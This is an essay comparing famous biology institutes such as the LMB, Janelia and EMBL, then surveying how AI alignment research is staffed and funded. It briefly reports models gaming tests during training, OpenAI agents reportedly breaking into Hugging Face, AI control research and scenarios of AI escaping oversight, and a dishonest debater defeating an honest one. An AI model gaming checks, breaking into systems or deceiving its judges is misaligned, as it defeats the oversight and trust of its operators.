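Much of this describes the LMB, but Hollingsworth and his colleagues knew which organisations had succeeded when they judged how nurturing the leaders were. "Moderate" is also vague, so if an institute with six fields fails, a supporter of the theory can say it had too few or too many.

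He also lists central control of budgets and staff numbers as a fault, yet at Rockefeller, his best example, the president decided on money, appointments and laboratory space. The LMB also divides its budget centrally. The theory may still hold if what matters is who controls the money, because at both places that person was a working or former scientist who knew the people asking for it.

### Rockefeller grows old

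Rockefeller, the LMB's closest match, opened as an institute in 1901 with money from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller and had laboratories instead of departments. When the head of a laboratory left, the laboratory usually closed, so the institute could move into a new field without persuading scientists in an old one to accept cuts. For many years, 20 to 25 young scientists had to leave for every one who got a permanent post. The ratio at the LMB today is probably about the same.

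By the late 1980s the system had become a handicap. Young biologists at Stanford or Harvard had their own laboratories, while at Rockefeller most still worked under a senior professor. As the professors retired, the university found it hard to attract equally good replacements. In 1990 the average age of the tenured staff was 58, and Rockefeller had recruited only one senior scientist from outside in five years.

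David Baltimore, who became president that year, faced a $12.3 million deficit and gave more young scientists their own laboratories. He resigned in 1991, partly because of a dispute over a paper he had published with colleagues at MIT. His successor, Torsten Wiesel, opened twenty laboratories headed by untenured scientists in about four and a half years.

The four major prizes in 1999 and 2000 that Hollingsworth takes as proof of Rockefeller's recovery are weak evidence, since Günter Blobel, who won the 1999 Nobel prize for medicine, had done his main work in the 1970s. Rockefeller's history is better evidence that early independence matters to young scientists. It kept its money, its name and its lack of departments, but still got into trouble when its competitors offered independence earlier.

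### Twenty creative groups

Heinze, Shapira and colleagues (2009), in *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research*, studied individual research groups in two newer fields, nanotechnology and human genetics. They identified 76 scientists in Europe and the United States by asking 185 experts to nominate highly creative work and adding the winners of relevant prizes. From these they chose twenty cases, fifteen of them in nanotechnology, and conducted 44 interviews about how the work came about.

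Small group size was highly influential in fifteen cases and had some influence in four more. The groups typically had six to eight researchers when they did the work, and many had started with a leader and one student or postdoc. Several grew quickly after their success, and Heinze and his colleagues suspected that this growth made the groups less creative by turning their leaders into managers.

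Six to eight people is also about the size of an ordinary British biology group. If most groups are small, most creative groups will be small even if size has no effect on creativity. Heinze's team had no comparison sample of uncreative groups of different sizes, so the fifteen cases are weaker evidence for an effect of size than they appear.

Money the group leader could spend freely, such as core funding from the institution, was highly important in eight cases and had some influence in seven. In the other five it apparently played no part. Some university groups got by through imaginative use of small grants from several agencies. Their leaders complained that agencies wanted preliminary results before paying for work in a new field, and one said it took five years after changing subject to build the credibility to get a grant.

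The interviews also showed that groups talked to people in their own building mostly about broad ideas and skills they lacked. They usually discussed the details of the problem itself with groups in other organisations, some of them competitors. An institute that relied only on conversations in a canteen like the LMB's would miss these discussions.

The four groups in industrial laboratories worked under conditions similar to the LMB's, with steady funding, good instruments, expert technicians and freedom to follow their curiosity within a broad programme. One scientist remarked that such laboratories had plenty of equipment but few people, while universities had the opposite. By the time of the interviews, only one of the four groups still worked in industry, and many of the laboratories had closed or no longer allowed that kind of research.

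Heinze and colleagues admit that they could not separate the effect of a group's surroundings from that of its members' talent. They hoped to find conditions that talented people need. Their counts suggest that most of these conditions are helpful rather than necessary, since nearly every one was missing from at least one of the twenty groups.

### Do good places make good scientists?

Scientists at famous universities publish more than others. The universities may make them more productive, or may hire people who are already productive (a selection effect). Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, and his colleagues have done some of the best work on separating these explanations.

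*The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) examined 2,453 computer scientists at North American universities and some 200,000 of their publications. It concluded that scientists' output is associated with the department where they work now, not the one where they trained. It also reported that graduates of elite departments started out publishing more, which fits that conclusion poorly.

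In a 2019 paper, Samuel Way and others in the group compared matched pairs of computer scientists who had similar training but had taken jobs in departments of different prestige. Those in the more prestigious departments went on to publish more. Training made little difference to the number of papers, but it did affect how often other people cited them.

The group then studied what the prestigious departments were providing. Zhang and others published the results in 2022, and *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes the study's design. The study covered 78,000 academics in 25 disciplines. Among 778 mid-career academics who had changed universities, it matched those who moved to a university with more students and postdocs to similar academics who moved to one with fewer. Zhang and her colleagues concluded that additional students and postdocs explained most of the elite universities'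 advantage. Academics there led larger groups and so published more papers, but they had little advantage in papers they wrote without their group.

This is good evidence that surroundings matter, but it is hard to use in praise of the LMB, because the benefit came from larger groups and the LMB pays for only two postdocs and two students per group. If the laboratory makes its scientists better, it must do so in some other way, and the improvement is probably in something other than the number of papers.

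By contrast, *The European research elite* (2025) used a survey of academics in eleven European countries to compare the most productive with the rest, and found that features of their institutions predicted very little of the difference. Attitudes and habits predicted more, which the paper takes as support for the "sacred spark" theory that some people are more driven to do research wherever they work. However, the survey covered ordinary universities, which may differ too little to show what effect an unusual institute has.

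A more recent study, *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026), found that American academics who had trained abroad published 1.13 more papers a year than those who had trained in the United States, and 0.09 more papers among the most-cited 1 per cent. When the comparison was limited to people of the same rank, in the same field, institution and year, the gap in papers shrank only to 0.89 but the gap in highly cited papers disappeared, so the answer depends heavily on which papers are counted.

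Very successful papers therefore seem to be associated with the institution, while the number of papers seems to be associated with the person. This does not show that the institution caused the success, because a good institution also tries to hire people who are about to write such papers. Neither this study nor Clauset's group measured the kind of breakthroughs the LMB is famous for, which are too rare for these methods.

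### Janelia, a copy with a time limit

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose university investigators outperformed similar scientists funded by project grants, also built its own laboratory, Janelia, which opened in Virginia in 2006. Janelia's planners had studied the LMB and Bell Labs and openly used both as models. Its first director, Gerald Rubin, had earned his doctorate at the LMB in the 1970s.

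Janelia copied several of the LMB's features in a stricter form. Group leaders could have at most about six people and were supposed to work at the bench. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute paid for all the research and did not let group leaders apply for outside grants, whereas the LMB accepts some. Engineers, shared instruments and central services replaced staff that a university scientist would have to hire, and nobody had to teach undergraduates. Janelia also studied a narrower range of subjects than the LMB, mainly how circuits of nerve cells process information and how to see them at work.

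The planners chose not to offer tenure. Group leaders had renewable appointments of five or six years, and outside scientists reviewed their work before each renewal. Hughes could be ruthless about renewals because it had enough money to help people who left.

Janelia is best known for its tools, including fluorescent proteins and dyes that laboratories all over the world use to watch nerve cells fire. In 2020 its scientists, with colleagues at Google, published a map of the connections among about 25,000 nerve cells in the brain of a fruit fly, some eighty times as many cells as in the LMB's worm diagram of 1986. The map was too much work for a group of six, so Janelia had set up larger project teams alongside its small groups. By contrast, genome sequencing at the LMB had to move to a new institute when it outgrew a group.

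Eric Betzig, a Janelia group leader, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a microscope that can locate single molecules, but the work was not really Janelia's. Betzig and Harald Hess built the first version in Hess's living room in California, tested it at the NIH, and published the results in the year Janelia opened. Janelia had spotted them early, which speaks well of its recruiting.

Janelia later reorganised its research into areas, each meant to last about fifteen years before being replaced. One covers how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and a newer one covers how cells work together in living tissue. This time limit guards against the ageing that hurt Rockefeller. The LMB has had no such limit, and its three original divisions still exist.

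Janelia is the closest to a deliberate test of the LMB's model, but Hughes built only one and had no similar laboratory to compare it with. Hughes also spent heavily and recruited people who already had outstanding records. Twenty years is a short time to judge Janelia by prizes, since Winter's came 28 years after the work it recognised.

### Kendrew's laboratory in Heidelberg

Kendrew left the LMB to become the first director of EMBL, the European laboratory that Huxley had argued for, and ran it from 1974 to 1982. Ten countries funded it at first. Its main laboratory is in Heidelberg, and its outstations in Hamburg and Grenoble gave biologists access to a synchrotron and a neutron source. Gebel, Velu and Vidal-Puig warn that biology's equipment may be outgrowing any single laboratory, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. EMBL's founders had already faced this problem and shared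 the cost among governments.

Kendrew brought the LMB's emphasis on instruments to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) and gave their development its own division, but he did not adopt the LMB's permanent posts. EMBL's member states wanted scientists to return home with what they had learned, so most appointments were for a fixed term, and EMBL eventually limited almost all of them to nine years.

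Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus arrived at EMBL in Heidelberg in 1978, both at the start of their careers, and shared a laboratory. They bred thousands of families of mutant fruit flies and studied the embryos together through a microscope with two sets of eyepieces. In 1980 they described fifteen genes that control how the embryo divides into segments. They left Heidelberg soon afterwards and shared the 1995 Nobel prize for medicine with Edward Lewis. Dubochet's prize-winning method of freezing specimens also dates from EMBL's early years.

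Within about a decade, a new institute with hardly any permanent staff had done work that earned a share of two Nobel prizes. But both projects were quick, and the main part of the search for fly genes took only about two years. A nine-year limit starting with Perutz's first X-ray pictures would have expired in 1946, before the MRC had funded any of his work. Short contracts allow enough time for some important problems but not others, and scientists who know when their contracts end will choose problems they can finish in time.

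### The Basel Institute for Immunology

The Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche founded the Basel Institute for Immunology at the end of the 1960s and funded it without asking for products. It opened in 1971 and had about fifty scientists. Its first director, the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne, ran it without departments and let the scientists choose their own problems. Hardly any had permanent posts.

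Susumu Tonegawa, a Japanese molecular biologist who knew little immunology, came to Basel from California in 1971, when his American visa was running out. Immunologists could not explain how the body makes millions of different antibodies from a limited number of genes. Tonegawa compared the DNA of mouse embryos with the DNA of tumour cells that make an antibody, and found that two pieces of an antibody gene far apart in the embryo were joined in the tumour. Cells evidently shuffle pieces of antibody genes as they develop, and a few hundred pieces can make an enormous number of combinations.

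Tonegawa published this in 1976 and won the 1987 Nobel prize for medicine alone. Jerne had shared the 1984 prize with Köhler and Milstein, partly for theories that predated the institute. Köhler had done his doctoral research in Basel and returned there after his two years at the LMB. If a prize is credited to the place where the work was done, Basel can claim Tonegawa's and part of Jerne's, which is remarkable for an institute of fifty people.

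Basel therefore shows that an institute can do without permanent posts, although Tonegawa stayed for ten years, longer than EMBL would now allow. In 2000 Roche announced that it would replace the institute with a centre for medical genomics, and the immunologists had to leave. This shows the risk of depending on one funder. Jerne's institute had kept its freedom for three decades because Roche allowed it, and its scientific success did not oblige Roche to keep funding it.

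### Features against institutes

The table compares the main features of the LMB with those of four other institutes and an ordinary university science department. The last column grades the evidence that each feature helps scientists make important discoveries. "Moderate" means at least one study with a comparison group suggests that it does. "Weak" means the evidence consists of case histories, or the studies disagree. No feature is graded "strong", because nobody has assigned scientists to institutes at random.

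| Feature | LMB | Rockefeller | EMBL | Basel | Janelia | Ordinary department | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady internal money | Yes | Mostly in its early decades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Moderate |
| Regular contact between fields | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Moderate |
| Early independence | Yes | Too little by 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Weak |
| Shared instruments and expert help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Some | Weak |
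| Small groups | Yes | Mixed | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by rule | Usually | Weak |
| Permanent posts | For group leaders | Few | Very few | Very few | None | For most lecturers | Weak |
| No undergraduate teaching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Rule by a committee of equals | Until 1979 | No | No | No | No | Rarely | Very weak |

A feature that all five institutes in the table share says little about why they succeeded unless it is rare elsewhere. If 80 per cent of all research institutes have a feature that has nothing to do with success, the chance that five successful institutes all have it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If only 20 per cent have it, the chance falls to 0.03 per cent. Several of the five institutes also copied one another, which makes their shared features weaker evidence still.

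Freedom from teaching is a weak explanation for the success of these institutes. Every institute in the table has it, but only because research institutes by their nature do little teaching. It is rare in universities, yet at least four of Hollingsworth's six leading organisations taught undergraduates or medical students, and Sanger worked out the structure of insulin in a university department.

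The evidence for steady internal funding is stronger. The Howard Hughes study had a comparison group, and three-quarters of Heinze's creative groups had benefited from flexible core funds. Such funding is not essential, because Rockefeller's scientists continued to win prizes after coming to depend heavily on NIH grants. It is also not sufficient, because the MRC's university units had it for decades and most won no Nobel prize.

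The evidence for the value of contact between fields comes from Hollingsworth's control group and from the Paris and Harvard studies of who met whom. The latter measured joint papers and proposals rather than major discoveries. Ordinary departments also have tea rooms and seminars, but Hollingsworth's less successful organisations seem to have failed where departments hired and raised money separately, which gave their scientists little reason to talk to each other.

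Rockefeller provides the best evidence that early independence matters, because most of its other features stayed the same while its competitors gave young people more freedom. Half of Heinze's creative groups also had an early-career leader. However, many universities now give young scientists their own groups without achieving anything like the LMB's record, so early independence may no longer give an institute much of an advantage, though lacking it may still be a disadvantage.

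Shared instruments appear in nearly every success, from Liebig's glass bulbs to Janelia's dyes. They get a weak grade because nobody has compared similar scientists with and without them. Such a comparison would probably raise the grade, since the mechanism is clear in Kendrew's measurements. Small groups have been studied far more, but their grade is just as low because the studies contradict one another and ordinary departments have small groups too.

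The successful institutes differ most clearly in their use of permanent posts. EMBL and Basel did prize-winning work with almost none, so discovery in general does not require them. But Brenner's work on the worm and Henderson's on microscopy each took far longer than the nine-year limit on EMBL posts, and both depended on people who could stay. The evidence supports tenure mainly for institutes that want to attempt problems of that length.

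Of the features compared, Perutz's committee of equals has the weakest evidence of contributing to the LMB's success. No other institute in the table had such a committee, and the LMB continued to do prize-winning work after giving it up.

Careful hiring is not in the table because there is no good way to compare institutes on it. Every institute claims to hire the best people, and an outsider can judge that claim only by what those people later discovered, which is what the hiring is supposed to explain.

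## How alignment research is organised and funded

People setting up artificial intelligence (AI) research institutes now face many of the choices Janelia's planners faced, such as how long to fund scientists and who should pick the problems. Those working on alignment are making these choices quickly, and lately with a great deal of money.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their makers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds the aims of avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI systems under human oversight.

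For example, companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly by rewarding good answers. If the task is to write software and the reward depends on passing a set of tests, a model may find a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem. Training then reinforces the trick, and a model that has learned to misbehave in one mild way can become more likely to misbehave in others.

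Inoculation prompting is one way to reduce misbehaviour in AI models. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks the model to misbehave in the way they want to prevent. The model may still learn the misbehaviour, but because it is following an instruction, it is less likely to pick up a general habit of ignoring what people want. In ordinary use the instruction is absent, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes the method in a catalogue with some 800 links, whose compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

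Testing an idea like this takes a few people, a good model and the processing power (compute) to train it further. A handful of companies own the best models, which is one reason so much of the field works there.

### Teams inside the companies

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, with 30 of them at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

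*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2026), gives a much higher count. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 staff at four companies, with roughly 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. The gap between 15 and 200 probably comes mostly from definitions, since "safety" can include people who stop customers from misusing a chatbot, or who write policy, as well as alignment researchers.

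Safety staff are a small share of the workforce on any of these counts. Arb Research put them below 5 per cent at each of five companies. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic* (2026), an annotated organisation chart. If the 5 per cent ceiling still held, fewer than 150 of them worked on safety. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, so the average team would have had fewer than 12 people. The teams' subjects range from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to the model's character.

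Researchers at the companies seem to have more say over what they work on than outsiders might expect. Rohin Shah, who leads the alignment team at Google DeepMind, told prospective recruits that people generally choose their own topics, but have to persuade him that a project could plausibly reduce the risks from AI and then find enough colleagues to join it. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has complained, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything".

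This freedom has limits. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the Google DeepMind team now focuses more on getting its methods into production, which presumably favours projects that suit the company's current models.

Researchers at AI companies are also less free to publish than those at universities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a result would look. He said this put people off starting projects they might not be able to publish. This is one person's account, and the companies do publish a lot. For 2025, Arb Research lists 21 publications and other outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, though these counts exclude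 any work the companies held back.

Company researchers also have the most access to unreleased models and large amounts of compute. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. But access varies within the companies, according to the article, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

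### Non-profits, a government institute and universities

Independent non-profits try to combine the speed of a company with the freedom of academia. Redwood Research is known for its work on AI control, the study of how people could safely get useful work out of an AI system that might be trying to undermine them. In 2026 Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, another non-profit, tests what the leading models can do, and several of its staff came from the companies that make them.

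A third organisation, FAR.AI, raised over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Most of this seems to have come from a three-year grant of $28.7 million, listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant pays for more technical researchers, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance research team.

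The best-documented government institute is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has recruited over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to top models, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. It says it can operate like a start-up within government. Similar bodies in Canada and Australia help pay for AISI's grants to outside researchers.

University groups are smaller. The 2025 headcount lists ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, nine in Jacob Steinhardt's group and 15 in Krueger's, which it puts under Cambridge. Until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", in Krueger's words, but students now want to work on it.

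Universities have trouble keeping up with AI companies. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A doctorate can take six years, and in that time the models a student set out to study will be superseded several times.

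Many newcomers therefore train in short programmes outside the universities. MATS, the best known, matches people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications to it rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that alignment work needs. It received £845,790 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*.

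### Who pays, and for how long

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, made the grants to FAR.AI and ARENA and is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), in 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and that August it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

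Only part of this pays for research. Coefficient's technical team made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's description of a fellowship for people learning to make such grants.

The table gives estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) for six funders, covering all kinds of AI safety. The Bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it counts a different set of grants.

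| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
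| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10 million | $20 million |

On these figures, Coefficient would provide more than half of the six funders' money in 2026. The forecasts are rough; Longview's, for example, is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year.

Money may no longer be the main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient employee, argues that too few people can find and judge projects, or persuade someone to start them. The post is also a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to stress the shortage. But the Bulletin counts 70 people at Coefficient working on AI safety, which would make each responsible for about $14 million in 2026.

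Coefficient has responded by simplifying its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who holds the Fields Medal, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Most grants are short. Coefficient is paying for the first three in the table:

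| Recipient | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million | Three years |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million | Three years |
| Projects in AISI's Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million each | Four to six months if AISI pays directly, otherwise six months to two years |

None of these lasts as long as the LMB's five-year core funding. The lengths for the Alignment Project are recommendations from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

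The Alignment Project is the largest public programme funding alignment research. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, and the total later reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it explained that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed.

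AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, gave each shortlisted applicant a researcher to help improve the plan, and then funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. The average award was about £450,000. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could constrain an AI system, and a group at Stanford that wants to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

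AISI pays for the projects monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and reviews a final report, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Researchers usually also have a monthly call with an AISI sponsor. The funding can cover a doctoral student's work on the project but not a full four-year doctorate. Some recipients get cloud computing credits. AISI settles any limits on publication case by case.

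At a webinar, one applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of a funding decision left no time to hire anyone. AISI replied that applicants could build hiring into their timetable.

In February 2026 AISI promised a second round for that summer. It has since closed applications and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Several members of the team behind the programme left that year to found a new organisation, which may be part of the reason.

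### Eight researchers in London

The Alignment Project also led to a new research team. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs training programmes for AI safety researchers, had already worked with AISI. In its grant application, it promised to hire a team to collaborate with AISI's alignment researchers. Andrew Draganov, a participant in one of Arcadia's programmes, helped with the application. His role grew as the number of jobs grew, and he ended up leading the team. Arcadia later applied to Coefficient Giving for money to buy compute.

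The eight-person team took about four months to build. Draganov had to hire seven researchers at once, which he thinks is highly unusual. He paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal. They had to identify a gap in current AI safety research and explain how they would approach it and spread the results. He graded the proposals without knowing who had written them.

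Draganov found that proposals and references from senior people were the best guides to research ability, and thinks he would have judged it about as well without interviews. The interviews mostly helped him decide who would fit in. He felt he had wasted a lot of time on leads of varying usefulness. Erin Robertson, Arcadia's co-director, worked on the team's culture before anyone arrived, but did not claim to know yet whether it was good.

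### From Sequent to Resolution

Sequent's founders planned a much larger organisation. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and several colleagues from its alignment team joined with Timaeus, a non-profit whose head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics. They announced the new non-profit in 2026 and aimed to have 40 to 80 staff two years later. Many would work together in Berkeley, and others would work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

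Sequent's founders believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. They think the companies' mostly experimental work will not show in advance whether superintelligence is safe. A model that behaves well in tests might behave differently in a long, complicated task that nobody could test safely beforehand, and Sequent wanted principled reasons to expect good behaviour there too.

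One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough time and data. Nobody has such a proof for neural networks, the systems behind today's models, and the founders do not expect to find one. They hope instead to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

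They admit that no single approach is likely to work, so they want a portfolio of theory and experiment in which a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question to help a human judge who could not answer it alone. Game theory may show that the best strategies for both sides are safe, but this is no use if training never leads the systems to those strategies. Learning theory, the speciality of Timaeus, might reveal whether it does.

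The founders want people from these areas to work in the same building and talk regularly. If superintelligence were a few years away, separate organisations that compared ideas only every six months would have very few chances to learn from one another.

A few research directors will have substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas, and will report to Irving. The founders hope this will preserve the focus of a small team. They also said that one big organisation is easier to fund than several small ones, and can spread the cost of the security that companies may demand before sharing their strongest models. The plan relies heavily on AI to do much of the research.

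They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them models and security at once. They stayed independent partly because they "might need to yell" if they found only evidence that alignment is hard. They also thought research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. By default, they publish openly and fast, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm.

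The plan may disadvantage younger researchers. The founders do not intend to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and they will compete with other organisations for the few experienced researchers. They acknowledged both problems and asked for ideas on how to help.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is base funding, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much compute Resolution needs. The founders initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient, the only funder so far, took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, its largest for AI safety.

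The grant will pay for AI models to help with the research and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models. It will also pay salaries well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though Resolution cannot match the shares that companies offer. Resolution will give a small part of the grant to other research groups and shared services.

### "A random person from the internet"

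The founders of Sequent posted their announcement on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish. They listed themselves alphabetically, except that Irving came first because, they explained, the site would have put a less established user through a lengthy screening. To become a member, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

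Transformer treats such arrangements as a weakness of the whole field. Alignment researchers have built their own training programmes, raise money from a small circle of donors and often publish on their own forums. Many of them also work, live and socialise with one another in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. In Arcadia's case, Robertson worked part time for Coefficient while helping to set up a team that had applied to it for money, and was due to move there full time in June 2026. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

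The danger is that a few ideas spread because everyone knows the same people. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and so reinvent existing methods. Other critics compared research claiming that AI systems scheme against their makers with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour.

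The usual defence of insularity is that it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, choosing people for a new research team, found it much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Academic review in computer science also has serious faults, since overworked reviewers increasingly use chatbots to do the job. Researchers throughout machine learning now post their papers online before review.

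This is a good defence of publishing early but a less convincing one of ignoring outsiders, because reinventing a method also takes time. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons alignment researchers outside academia had given him for avoiding academic publication. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they did not know how to write academic papers. Only the third reason, that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to, concerned time.

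## Which features would carry over to alignment research

The LMB's habits worked because of conditions in Cambridge. The workshop gave Perutz and Kendrew an advantage because nobody sold the X-ray tube they needed. Patience worked because the structure of haemoglobin did not change between 1937 and 1959. An alignment institute could copy the workshop and the patience but gain little if its conditions were different.

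The table lists six features and the conditions behind them. Resolution's founders do not mention the LMB in their announcement, so the last two columns are inferences from the two records.

| Feature | Why it worked at the LMB | Does that hold in alignment research? | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pooled funding | Answers took decades, but people could check them | Partly | A five-year award with an early review |
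| Small independent groups | A few people could make progress, and bigger jobs moved elsewhere | Yes, except for training large models | About five people with many AI agents |
| A working scientist in charge | He could judge the work and had one official to persuade | Mostly | A director who still does research |
| Shared workshops | Nobody sold the best instruments | Yes for software and tests, less so for processors | Compute, research engineers and secure access to models |
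| Meeting places | Neighbours knew different things and had little reason to compete | Partly | A building shared with people from other fields |
| Permanent posts without teaching | Problems outlasted any grant | Depends on how soon advanced AI arrives | Guaranteed pay between projects |

### When would anyone know?

Other scientists can check a crystallographer's proposed protein structure by calculating the diffraction spots it would produce and comparing them with the measured ones. The MRC could leave Perutz alone for years partly because, if he ever finished, others could tell whether he was right.

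Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts alignment research by how well people can test it. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies when answering a standard set of questions. What he calls empirical alignment research resembles biology or physics, where scientists disagree about what a result means but can make predictions and run another experiment. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people can only think and argue. His examples include accounts of how an AI system might escape human control and overall plans for preventing it.

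By this definition, Einstein's work on relativity was not conceptual research, because other physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging empirical science and a much weaker one of judging philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take some conceptual research too.

On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, gave an example of how a test can miss a problem. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on a chatbot called Sparrow, which could answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions decently but wrote horribly racist poems. Irving fears a larger surprise when AI systems surpass human ability, because all the companies' evidence comes from before that point.

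In 1950 no reviewer could have told whether Perutz would succeed, but by 1959 anyone could see that he had. Conceptual work may never produce such a clear result, so an institute could support a mistaken idea for twenty years without finding out. The LMB's kind of freedom therefore probably suits empirical work much better than conceptual work.

Some conceptual claims do become testable. The hope behind debate between AI systems is that honest arguments will win. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested this by having two people argue about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, then challenging the honest debater to point it out. Barnes had fixed several earlier problems quickly, but Irving says nobody has a good solution to this one.

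The experiment needed volunteers and a theory worth testing, but not an advanced AI model. An institute with theorists and experimenters in one building should do this kind of work well.

Weak tests also make the director's judgement more important. Perutz had to rely on his judgement only until a result arrived, whereas an alignment director might have to do without one. A working researcher can judge better than an administrator, but would need critics who do not share the same assumptions. The director would also need time, which fundraising could take up. Perutz dealt mainly with Himsworth, while Resolution's founders are preparing to raise at least ten times their first target if their early work goes well.

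### Haemoglobin by 2048

Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed, who interviewed him. Arb Research collected the dates by which leaders of AI companies expect AI to do all AI research by itself, which range from mid-2027 to 2035. Other forecasters expect human-level AI only around the middle of the century.

Perutz took twenty-two years to get from his first X-ray pictures to a blurred map of haemoglobin. A project that long starting now would finish in 2048, which is soon enough under the slowest AI forecasts but nearly two decades too late under Irving's.

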